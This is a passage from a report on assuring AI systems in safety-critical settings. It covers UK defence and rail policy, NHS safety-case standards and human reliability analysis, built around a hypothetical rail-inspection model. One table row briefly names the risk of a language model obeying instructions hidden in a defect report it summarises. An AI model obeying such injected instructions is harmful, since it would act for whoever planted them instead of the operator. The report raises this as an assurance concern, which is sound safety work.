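Cockburn and Farrow reached a similar view in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) by reviewing the directive's requirements. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a machine-written news summary, they identified eight areas of difficulty, including whether the evidence and argument are adequate, how people interact with AI, and ethics. They concluded that the directive is a foundation, but applying it well will take better methods and guidance and more capable organisations.

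Some of that guidance now exists. The Defence AI Centre, which gives technical support across the Ministry, published a handbook for practitioners in early 2026. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's templates for "model cards", which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations. The handbook also covers "system cards" for the risks of the whole system and its surroundings. In the track example, a system card would have a place to record that the inspectors had no time to look at the flags, which a good score on a model card would not reveal. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

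Contracts may take longer to change. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Britain has no separate route for buying software or AI, so AI purchases follow assumptions made for hardware. A system that did well in tests can fail six months into service as conditions change. JSP 936 therefore requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS argues that this requirement has not yet become concrete. A supplier that has delivered a finished product has little reason to pay for years of monitoring unless the contract requires it.

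### The American position

The US defence department has a separate route for buying software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, designed for fast and frequent releases. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the pathway and related policies give a project team enough guidance to buy AI. They invented two projects, one for an AI system that recommends targets to a human operator and one for a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They followed both through the planning phase and rated the guidance on five concerns. A rating of "explicit" meant a team could act on the guidance directly, and "partial" meant it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently.

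| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in supplementary guidance, which a team could overlook |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where training data came from or checking its labels |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its exact data, model and software |
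| Maintenance and updates | Partial | No set thresholds for detecting a decline in performance or for retraining |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review to check that people can supervise and override the system |

The department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI address human oversight, including accountability, limits on use, and the ability to disengage a system. But the pathway sets no point before development at which someone must confirm that a project has built these in. A project manager could therefore know the policy, complete every required planning document, and still reach development without a working override. Lugo and Davis found the existing guidance generally sufficient for the flight planner, because a reviewer can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather. An operator who supervises a targeting model also has to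 recognise when the model is outside the conditions it can handle.

They recommend an AI-specific branch of the pathway, with these requirements written into its standard documents. Their evidence is limited to policies as of November 2025, two hypothetical projects and the judgement of one analyst, who had direct experience of defence purchasing. They identify gaps in the written guidance, but real teams may fill those gaps well or ignore good guidance.

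Another proposal, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), would make assurance continue for as long as the department uses a system. It divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. It treats a system's learning during use as a form of internal drift, which is close to the British aviation authority's concern about adaptive systems.

### Rail relies on its existing rules

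In January 2026, three government ministers asked the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, to explain how it would enable safe innovation with AI to support economic growth. It replied with its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026). The regulator says that its role is "not to regulate AI itself" and that it will apply existing law without adding technology-specific rules. GBRX, the railway's strategic technology body, also sees no need for wholly new ways of assuring AI.

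The regulator planned to publish a Digital Safety Strategy between July and September 2026. The strategy would tell railway companies to manage digital risks, including those from AI, within their safety management systems, as they do other risks. It would also call for more cooperation between manufacturers and the companies that use their products. The shared software thread on the Cambrian lines is a good argument for such cooperation.

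Updated guidance on railway safety regulations and the Common Safety Method was due between October and December 2026. A review of the regulations had found that few people in the industry knew about the existing standards and guidance. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, has researched how to assure AI, how people work with it and how it fits into safety management systems.

The guidance could usefully explain how the method's three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable apply to AI. Comparison with a similar system resembles the defence test of equivalence, but an image model may not be similar enough to a person walking the track. If it isn't, and no code of practice covers the new use, the operator has to estimate the risk directly. That estimate would carry the uncertainty that the aviation authority wants the safety case to cover.

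The Office of Rail and Road also plans to report by March 2027 on AI in the approval process, covering applicants who use it to produce evidence, assessment bodies that use it to evaluate that evidence, and the regulator's own possible use of it to assess applications. This could save a great deal of time, but it could also weaken independent review if the applicant, the assessor and the regulator all used similar models, because they might all miss the same problem.

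### What the applicant still has to decide

Defence and rail officials agree that AI should fit into existing safety arrangements and that the organisation using it must keep managing the AI's risks after approval. They differ more on updates. The aviation authority prefers fixed models for now, JSP 936 allows controlled modification, and the American pathway encourages frequent releases. The rail regulator's plan takes no position on whether a model should stay fixed.

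All of them leave the hardest numbers to the applicant. The track operator would have to propose how many missed defects are acceptable, how often to check the model's performance, how far performance can fall before inspections stop, and how much testing an update needs. The MOD reasonably explains that the technologies and uses vary too much for one set of rules. For example, a monthly check might be enough for a model that sorts invoices but far too infrequent for one that guides aircraft.

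The drawback is that each applicant has to work out its own answers, and each reviewer has to judge them with little to compare them to. The aviation authority reduces this problem by asking applicants to agree their approach with it early in the design, before they spend years collecting the wrong evidence. That still requires reviewers who know enough about AI to reject a weak proposal, and the Ministry's officers report that such people are scarce.

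## How can one argument cover the model, the people and the policies?

The number of missed defects that a track operator can accept depends on its staff and rules as well as its image model. The operator can manage with a weaker model if its inspectors have time to check extra photographs, but needs a better one if its repair teams are slow. Its argument therefore has to cover all three together, and the operator must first decide what else, if anything, the argument will cover.

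### Drawing the boundary and dividing the claim

One useful test is to include in the argument anything that could make the top claim false if it changed. Things the operator controls, such as the inspectors' rota, go in as claims, and things it doesn't control, such as the weather, go in as assumptions to watch.

This test exposes another gap in the track example, which followed each defect only from photograph to closure. If a contractor then welds the rail badly, or somebody reopens the wrong stretch, the danger returns even though every earlier stage worked. The argument therefore needs separate claims about repair and reopening.

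The operator could divide the top claim by organisation, much as the three levels of railway safety case do. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) proposes a similar arrangement for factory robots, with separate claims from the component supplier, the manufacturer and the operating company. Each organisation can then supply the evidence it holds. The weakness is that a hazard can pass between organisations without any of them being responsible for it.

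Dividing by hazard avoids that problem. The track operator faces at least two hazards: a dangerous defect in an open line, and a needless closure that sends passengers onto the roads, where travel is riskier. The operator would probably do best to divide the argument by hazard at the top and by stage below that, with one named owner for each claim at the bottom.

### The four modules of the BIG argument

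The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli and colleagues developed at York, is a template for such a case. It has four modules, each a separate argument that supports or limits the others.

| Module | What it has to show | In the track example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected | Passengers on a branch line don't bear far more risk than those on the main line |
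| System safety | The whole system is safe enough throughout its life, both inside and outside its operating context | Few dangerous defects stay in an open line, and staff stop relying on photographs when snow covers the rails |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one job meets the safety requirements that the system argument gives it | The image model flags at least 98% of visible defects |
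| General-purpose model | The capabilities of a model built without one final use in mind don't lead to unacceptable outcomes | A language model that summarises defect reports doesn't obey instructions hidden in one |

The ethics module uses four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for autonomy. Its justice argument must show that no one bears risk without getting any benefit, which can change what the model's developers must test. For example, a model that finds 99% of defects on main lines but 80% on a branch line with a twentieth of all defects finds 98% overall. That satisfies the model requirement in the table, but the fairness claim needs a separate result for the branch line.

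Habli and colleagues illustrate the link between system safety and the model with an AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden drop in the dose can make a patient's blood pressure collapse, and a sudden rise can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. The researchers counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses as large. They then compared the model's recommendations with what clinicians had done for the same patients:

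| Source of the doses | Large changes | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

To get this improvement, they gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a training penalty for large changes, which are a clinical hazard. The penalty is λ × max(|change| − 0.75, 0), where λ sets its strength. A change of 0.5 incurs no penalty, while a change of 1.0 incurs a penalty of 0.25λ.

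The model's results also affect the other modules. The model still recommends large dose changes nearly three times as often as clinicians make them, so the system argument needs another safeguard. A program could simply block every large change, but clinicians sometimes made such changes too, presumably for good reasons. If the safeguard is a doctor's approval, the doctor must be free to refuse the recommendation, which the ethics module covers under autonomy. The test measured only how the doses changed, not whether patients treated this way would do better.

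The general-purpose module covers models such as large language models. It can contain an argument that a model is incapable of causing the unacceptable outcome, or that controls reduce the risk enough. Either argument is little evidence of how well the model does a particular job. For example, evidence that a language model won't help anyone build a weapon does not show that it keeps the word "urgent" when it summarises a defect report. The purpose-specific module has to cover how the model does its job, along with any documents the operator gives it to consult.

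Habli and colleagues take their examples from different systems, including a robot that helps people dress and a satellite that detects wildfires. No example covers all four modules, and they call for case studies of real systems. Their template is a sensible list of what to connect, but they have not yet shown that the connections hold in one complete deployment.

### Finding harm when no part has failed

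System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts by examining control, meaning who or what gives instructions and what information comes back. Many other hazard analyses start by asking what happens if a part breaks. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who criticised safety cases for encouraging one-sided evidence, led the development of STPA.

In the method described in *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025), analysts first list the losses that the people concerned would not accept, then the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers and look for unsafe control actions, which are instructions that would create a hazard. An instruction can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong for the circumstances, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time. The analysts then work out what could cause each unsafe action and write a constraint to prevent it.

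Suppose the inspection train runs every five days, and the rules give staff seven days after a crack is confirmed to repair it or close the line. The model flags the same crack on every run. An inspector correctly confirms it each time, and the software saves the new confirmation over the old one. This restarts the seven days, so the deadline never arrives. The model, the inspector, the software and the maintenance staff have all done what their instructions require, and each would pass a separate test.

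An STPA analyst could find this problem by asking how the instruction to close the line might come too late. The staff who close lines rely on a date in the record, so the analyst would then ask what could make that date wrong. This leads to the constraint that the deadline must run from the first confirmation. To meet it, the software has to recognise the same crack in different photographs, so the assurance case needs a new claim that it can do this, with its own evidence.

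Zhou and Chen also apply STPA to ethics, since losses can include loss of fairness or reputation. The method doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the operator still has to decide which ones matter most. It also depends on an accurate picture of who controls what. If a night supervisor habitually reopens lines by telephone but the diagram shows only the official procedure, the analysts will miss whatever can go wrong in those calls.

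### Evidence about policies

Institutions often offer a written policy as evidence that they control a risk, but the document shows only that the policy exists. The operator also needs evidence that staff follow the policy and that following it has the intended effect.

| Claim | Evidence that the policy exists | Evidence that people follow it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: inspectors can recognise the defects on this line | Course syllabus | Assessment records matched to the names on each shift | Inspectors judge measured defects more accurately after the course |
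| Staffing: an inspector looks at every flag within 24 hours | Rota | Time stamps for all flags, including those at weekends | Confirmed defects reach the repair team before they become dangerous |
| Escalation: an unsure inspector gets an engineer's decision | Procedure and on-call number | A sample of doubtful flags, showing how many went to an engineer | The engineers' decisions agree with later trackside measurements |
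| Procurement: the supplier cannot change the model without telling the operator | Contract clause | Versions installed on the train compared with the supplier's notices | The operator's retest detects a deliberately weakened version |
| Redress: people harmed by a wrong decision can get it corrected | Complaints procedure | Case files with dates and outcomes | Corrections reach those people, and the same error stops recurring |

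Records of compliance can mislead if they include only the cases in which somebody used the policy. Suppose inspectors referred 40 doubtful flags to engineers last year and got an answer to each within two hours, but a sample of old flags suggests that they settled another 200 doubtful cases alone. They would have followed the procedure in only 40 of 240 doubtful cases, or about 17%, even though the log shows no failures.

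Evidence that a policy works is the hardest to get. If accuracy improves after a training course, the cause might be better screens that the operator bought in the same month. The operator could train staff at one depot first and compare it with another, although two depots are a small sample and their lines may differ.

Staff sometimes have good reasons to depart from a policy. Habli and colleagues describe a study of drug infusions in intensive care, where the written procedure required nurses to have a prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, a doctor might tell a nurse to start at once and leave the prescription until later. An auditor would count this as a breach, but strict compliance could have delayed treatment. An AI system that required an electronic prescription before proceeding would have enforced the policy and removed the flexibility that patients needed. The hospital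 should study how people actually work before it treats the written procedure as part of the operating context.

Redress is relevant to preventing derailments. Inspectors who expect unfair blame for missed defects may confirm every doubtful flag to protect themselves, which causes more needless closures. Complaints also provide evidence of errors that the operator's own checks missed.

### Paired safety cases in English hospitals

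Application conditions link the supplier's argument to the deploying institution's argument. Adler and Klaes treat each component's case as a module with a guarantee and a set of these conditions, or demands. For example, the guarantee for an infrared sensor that detects workers by their body heat may depend on limits on what they wear.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two standards for this relationship. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to manage the clinical risks of its product, and DCB0160 requires the organisation deploying the system to manage the clinical risks of using it. Each produces a safety case and appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety. As in rail, the manufacturer can reuse its case, but each hospital needs its own.

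A hospital's safety case can build on its software supplier's. Concentric, which sells software for recording patients' consent to treatment, provides a *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* with a section for the safeguards that the hospital must put in place. The hospital can fill in this section by filtering Concentric's list of hazards. Suppliers can pass on responsibility for a substantial share of hazards in this way. *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report* lists 34 potential hazards and classes 9 of them as implementation issues.

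A hospital that copies a safeguard from the supplier's list into its own document still has to put it into practice. If the safeguard is a backup for staff to use when the software is down, the hospital needs paper forms on the ward and evidence that staff can find and use them.

Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, measured how often both documents exist. They sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments. The same product counts once for each organisation that uses it. Among deployments with usable data:

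- 17.3% had both safety cases.
- 8.7% had only the manufacturer's.
- 4.6% had only the deploying organisation's.
- 70.1% had neither.

The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. In the median organisation, about a quarter of the technologies had both documents. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance. The largest of these had 50 technologies, so full compliance is possible at a fair scale.

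These figures cover digital technology in general, but some hospitals counted only their main record systems, while others listed hundreds of products. Only 147 of the 239 organisations gave enough information to calculate a compliance rate, and those with the worst records may have been the least able to answer. A missing document doesn't prove that a product is dangerous. Oskrochi and colleagues also did not judge the quality of the safety cases that did exist, and they know of some that were lightly edited templates or unadapted copies from another organisation. The share with two good safety cases is therefore probably lower than the share with two documents.

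Enforcement is weak. Oskrochi and colleagues call compliance a legal requirement, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the present duty as one to "have regard to" the standards. Recent legislation allows a stronger duty to comply and extends it to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use those powers. Its focus groups found the current compliance mechanisms insufficient and identified gaps in the coverage of AI and of interactions between complex systems. In its consultation, NHS England asks whether the standards should cover connections with third-party systems and accountability for risks that can transfer from one system to another. The restarting deadline in the track example is one such risk.

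### What a supplier can keep secret

A hospital or rail operator may need evidence that a supplier regards as a trade secret. Adler and Klaes discussed this conflict at a workshop with industry, insurers and standards bodies. The supplier could hide the inside of its module and show customers only the module's guarantee and demands. They conclude that this has limits, because organisations know different things and so can find different counterarguments. For example, a track engineer might notice that all the test photographs show dry rails, but only if the supplier reveals what is in the test set. Similarly, a customer who saw only the guarantee for the Cambrian signalling system could not have found the system's shared software thread.

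ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests that the supplier could keep commercially sensitive evidence in a repository open only to certain assessors and auditors, and give other readers a less detailed version of the case. This keeps the evidence confidential while letting someone outside the company check it. But an assessor who doesn't know the operator's railway may not think to ask about wet rails. The operator should therefore send its own questions, and the contract should require the assessor to report any it could not answer from the evidence.

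Much of what an operator needs isn't very secret. It can judge a good deal from the conditions the tests covered, the known types of error, the version number and the supplier's promises about updates, without seeing the model's source code or internal parameters. It can also test the model on its own photographs. Some suppliers disclose more. Concentric publishes its *Clinical safety case report* "in the interest of transparency", although a company selling consent software may have less to hide than one selling a new AI model.

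If a supplier refuses to provide an essential fact, the operator can't assume the answer. It can narrow its claim, add a safeguard that works whatever the answer is, or buy something else.

### Assuring a model of UK airspace

Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) is a method for building assurance cases about safety and other goals, such as fairness, accuracy or explainability. It has an open-source online tool, and its diagrams use much the same elements as GSN. Its developers want researchers, users and regulators to build the argument together.

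*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) applies TEA to a digital twin of the airspace over England. A digital twin is a computer model of a real system that takes in data from it and predicts its behaviour. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, built this one to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft.

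The top claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Keane and colleagues chose accuracy over safety because the twin is for training and testing, not for controlling live traffic. They divided the claim into four parts:

1. The data accurately represent real flights, airspace and weather.
2. The virtual airspace replays past flights in agreement with those data.
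3. The predictor generates flights that agree with the replay.
4. The connection to the AI agents preserves this accuracy, and people can assess the agents' performance and plans.

This order helps to locate errors. Suppose a controller tells a pilot to descend when ready, but the records show an instruction to descend at once. The simulated aircraft then descends too early, even if the predictor is perfect. The team uses radar data to see when the real aircraft began to descend, and corrects the label. But each part depends on the ones before it, so a predictor could match the replay closely while both contain the same mistake.

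Two claims show how much depends on the definition of "sufficient". The first concerns GPT-5, a language model that creates practice scenarios from written requests. The team requires the scenarios to match the requests on every benchmark in which the aircraft don't come into conflict, and GPT-5 passed after automatic feedback on its errors. The second claim is that simulated descents of the Boeing 737-800 resemble real ones. The distributions of time taken to reach the bottom of the descent differ by an average shift of about 32 seconds. At the point where they differ most, the shares of simulated and real aircraft that have finished descending are about 16 percentage points apart. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for these differences, so nobody can yet say whether the simulation is accurate enough. They state that they do not claim to have assured the twin, and describe the case as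 a map of the evidence still needed.

They also assume for now that the twin and the agents can have separate assurance cases, but acknowledge that new behaviour could emerge when the two interact. For example, if simulated aircraft descend slightly too fast, an agent could learn to leave gaps that are safe in the twin but too small for real aircraft. The twin might still meet its accuracy target and the agent might pass every test inside it, so the problem would appear only when the agent's decisions were compared with real flights.

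### Can anyone review a case this wide?

The airspace case has eleven main claims, but Keane and colleagues described only two narrower ones in detail, partly because a full treatment would have needed a long appendix. The case omits safety, security, most of the ethical questions, staffing and procurement, so an argument about a whole deployment would be larger still. In the track example, five policies with three kinds of evidence each already make 15 items for one line.

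In hospitals, for example, reviewers may have little time for each case. A manufacturer's documents commonly exceed 30,000 words, according to *What is DCB 0129?* by Safehand, a consultancy that sells help with this paperwork. *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (BMJ Group, 2026) reports that NHS trusts average the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers, and that many officers have other duties. Oskrochi and colleagues found an average of 107 technologies per trust. Assuming 220 working days a year, a trust's officers have fewer than three days a year between them for each technology, in which to read the supplier's case, write the hospital's own and check that the safeguards work. They typically have only 9 to 12 hours of training for the role.

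Splitting the case into modules lets a software specialist read one part and a staffing expert another. But both would miss the restarting deadline, because the fault lies in how the software's records and the maintenance rules fit together. Somebody therefore has to review the connections between modules. A reviewer can do this by following a single dangerous crack from the camera to the repaired rail and asking for the evidence at each step. A few such traces would test the parts of the argument that specialists are most likely to miss, though they would not find every hazard.

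Another option is to require less assurance for low-risk products. The NHS focus groups widely supported tiered requirements, which would leave more time for systems that could seriously harm patients. A checklist would be even quicker, as Adler and Klaes concede, and few people understand both safety and data science. Adler and Klaes still prefer assurance cases because a checklist can leave out whatever is unusual about a new system.

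Institutions could also share the work. Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database of manufacturers' safety cases and a way for hospitals to learn from each other's assessments. This would save dozens of hospitals from separately checking the same product. Sharing could also make careless copying easier, so a hospital should reuse the product review but still collect its own evidence on staffing, training and escalation.

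## Can the argument count on people to catch the system's errors?

Institutions often support a safety claim by stating that a person reviews every decision. In the track example, this usually means that an inspector looks at every flag. But leaving a photograph unflagged is also a decision. Most photographs get no flag and nobody looks at them, so this review can't catch the system's worst error, which is failing to flag a cracked rail.

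Suppose a new, larger test contains 1,000 visible defects and the model misses 30. Inspectors see the other 970 and wrongly dismiss 5% of them, or about 49. Together, the model and the inspectors miss about 79 defects, or 7.9%, compared with 3% for the model alone. The inspectors increase the number of misses because they see only flags, so they can remove a correct flag but can't add a missing one. They are there to prevent needless visits. If the model also raises 4,030 false flags, an operator without inspectors would have to visit 5,000 places to find 970 defects.

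The system's miss rate is the product of the two error rates, 3% and 5%, or 0.15% of defects, only if inspectors check every photograph, their errors are independent of the model's, and either a flag or an inspector's own finding is enough to trigger action. The table shows how many defects per 1,000 the system misses under other arrangements.

| What inspectors do | Their errors are independent of the model's | They miss 40% of what the model missed |
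|---|---|---|
| See only flags, and can dismiss them | 79 | 79 |
| Check every photograph, and can dismiss flags | 50 | 61 |
| Check every photograph, but can't dismiss flags | 1.5 | 12 |

Having inspectors check everything helps much less if one inspector can still dismiss a correct flag. The operator could send dismissed flags to a second inspector, but the benefit depends on how often the second inspector repeats the first one's mistake.

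### From a claim about people to an error probability

Nuclear and rail engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people will fail at tasks that a safety case depends on. *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls for analysts to identify every human action that affects safety, including errors that stay hidden until something else goes wrong. Wrongly dismissing a flag is one of these errors, since the rail may not break for months.

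Analysts then divide each task into steps. "Review the flag" might become opening the photograph at full size, finding the marked area, deciding whether the mark is a crack or a smear of grease, comparing it with the previous run and recording the result. For each step, the analysts ask what could go wrong, whether by mistake or through a deliberate shortcut, and what would reveal the error in time. They also consider conditions that affect performance, such as lighting, training, workload and screen design.

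They estimate a human error probability only after this, and only if the case needs numbers. They raise the estimate where an earlier error makes a later one more likely, and they set a minimum for the combined probability of several errors. If four inspectors each missed 5% of defects independently, all four would miss the same defect only once in 160,000 times. ONR advises its inspectors to look closely at any claimed probability below one in 100,000, because unpredicted errors may then matter more than those in the calculation.

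ONR accepts a human action as part of a safety measure only if people have enough time, adequate information and suitable training. On an existing site, they also need written procedures that they demonstrably follow. The track operator's claim could fail for lack of time alone. If one run produces 2,000 flags and each takes 30 seconds to judge properly, the work takes almost 17 hours, so an inspector on an eight-hour shift could judge fewer than half of the flags, even without a break.

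ONR gives more weight to evidence from walking through a task at the real plant than from discussing it around a table, and it may expect realistic simulations of new and dangerous work. It is wary of relying on operating records alone, because people under-report errors. This problem is especially severe for the track operator, because nobody knows that an inspector wrongly dismissed a crack until someone finds the crack later.

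In 2012 the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) introduced the Railway Action Reliability Assessment, a method for estimating human error rates in rail. Gibson, Mills and colleagues (2013) described it in *Railway action reliability assessment, a railway-specific approach to human error quantification*. Ciani, in *Improving Human Reliability Analysis for Railway Systems Using Fuzzy Logic*, calls it the only published method made specifically for railways. By ONR's standard, an operator that borrowed an error rate from any such source would have to show that the original task resembled judging an AI system's flags.

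Some organisations try to avoid analysing human error by showing that the risk would be acceptable even if people always failed. ONR objects that they still have to find all the possible human errors, and that this approach gives them no reason to look for cheap improvements. For example, a track operator that relied on it might never try a better screen.

### Why two checks may be little better than one

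A model and an inspector can both miss a defect because it is hard to see, even if neither influences the other. Software engineers found the same problem when they built two versions of a program to back each other up. As *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system* explains, if one version fails on a random input, that input was probably difficult, so the other is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

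Suppose that shadow or dirt makes 10% of track defects hard to see. The model misses 21% of these and inspectors miss 32%. On the remaining defects, the model misses 1% and inspectors miss 2%, so their overall error rates are still 3% and 5%. If they work separately, about 7 defects in 1,000 get past both, over four times the 1.5 you get by multiplying the overall rates.

People are also less likely to catch the system's errors when its output influences their own checks. An inspector who knows that the model found nothing may look less carefully. ONR calls this "human-system dependence", meaning that people rely so heavily on automatic protection that they no longer do their own part reliably.

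The most widely used equations for dependence come from a 1983 American handbook for nuclear plants, known as THERP. The chance of a second error after a first is *d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*, where *k* is the chance of an error when the tasks are independent and *d* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The handbook was written for successive human actions, but the same equation can illustrate an inspector checking a model's work. In this example, *k* is 5%, the model has missed 30 defects in 1,000, and inspectors can't dismiss the model's flags.

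| Dependence | *d* | Chance that the inspector also misses the defect | Defects missed by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Low | 1/20 | 9.75% | 2.9 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 18.6% | 5.6 |
| High | 1/2 | 52.5% | 15.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30 |

The 40% in the earlier table falls between moderate and high dependence, at a *d* of about 0.37.

These levels are less exact than they look. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values of *d*. The handbook recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated *d* from students' errors on a simplified reactor simulator and found values from about 0.2 to 1 across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which both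 actions failed, so the study is stronger evidence that dependence varies than it is for any particular value.

*Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) describes a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Analysts ask whether two tasks share equipment, timing, staff, location or procedures, and then how an error in the first task would change the conditions for the second. If the first error leaves people with a wrong understanding of the situation, the quick version adds a 30% chance of failure. Combined with the inspectors' basic 5%, that gives 33.5%, well below THERP's 52.5% for high dependence.

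New information might break the link between one error and the next. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that errors in separate tasks are linked when people keep the same mistaken picture of events. A slip of the hand doesn't make the next error more likely if the person still understands the situation. Bringing in a different crew doesn't guarantee independence, because the new crew may share the old one's assumptions. A second track inspector who sees the same dim photograph, with the first inspector's "no defect" beside it, learns almost nothing new. An ultrasonic reading or a photograph from another angle would help more.

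The operator would do best to measure how often inspectors miss defects that the model also missed. To estimate a rate near 40% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it would need about 92 defects that the model missed. If the model misses 3% of defects, the operator would need to run it on about 3,100 known defects to get that many. The inspectors would also have to work at their usual speed and on their usual screens, or the test would not measure their reliance on the model.

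### Do people notice when the system is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting correct automated advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could verify the answer themselves, they switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials. The figure was 9.0% for 702 members of the public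 of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier survey in nine countries.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help, but the groups also differed in ability. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The public therefore had more reason to take advice. The cadets were also less willing to change their answers in general, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

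The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong recommendations at random, so the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. An operator's inspectors might also change their answers more often if the operator exaggerated a system's test results.

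AI advice can also improve the work of experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Their average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0.

The result looks worse when estimates are judged by whether they fall on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. The experts followed the AI across that threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assessments. So the advice made estimates more accurate on average but moved more of them to the wrong side than to the correct side. A track operator should likewise measure how many dangerous defects inspectors miss, not just how closely they estimate the length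 of a crack.

The experts always worked alone first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, and ordinary inconsistency could explain some of the changed answers. The AI system also made large errors on about half the images. This made the study a hard test of judgement, but its results may not apply to a better system.

However, a more accurate system may not get better supervision. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new track model misses 10 defects in 1,000, down from 30, but inspectors who have come to trust it miss 90% of the defects it misses, up from 40%. The number of defects that both miss falls only from 12 to 9.

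Effort also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If an inspector can accept "no defect" with one click but must draw a box and fill in a form to report a crack, the extra work discourages the most important reports.

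Experiments may overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and other studies of this kind found much weaker evidence of bias. Many of the rest used online workers with no stake in the answer. This is encouraging for an operator with experienced inspectors, but even a small bias matters when one missed crack can derail a train.

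### Time, skill and the authority to disagree

Time pressure made Rosbach's experts err by more when they accepted bad advice, but it did not make them accept it more often. With a ten-second countdown, they still changed from a right answer to a wrong one in about 7% of assessments, but their average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight. An operator that counted only wrong decisions would have missed both effects.

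Loss of skill is a slower problem. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more work a machine does, the less practice people get for the moments when they must take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this now applies to people who supervise AI. They draw on other researchers' studies and ran no experiment of their own, so an operator can't learn from their paper how quickly its inspectors will lose skill. The operator could find out by regularly giving inspectors a batch of photographs without flags and tracking the results over the years, which would also give the inspectors practice.

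An inspector who spots an error also has to be able to act on it. Leach's *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors into the design and operation* gives an invented example of a system that watches station platforms through cameras. A safety officer notices that it keeps marking people in hoodies as high-risk and reports the problem. Investigators find that the system has learned to associate hoodies with trespassing, and engineers correct it.

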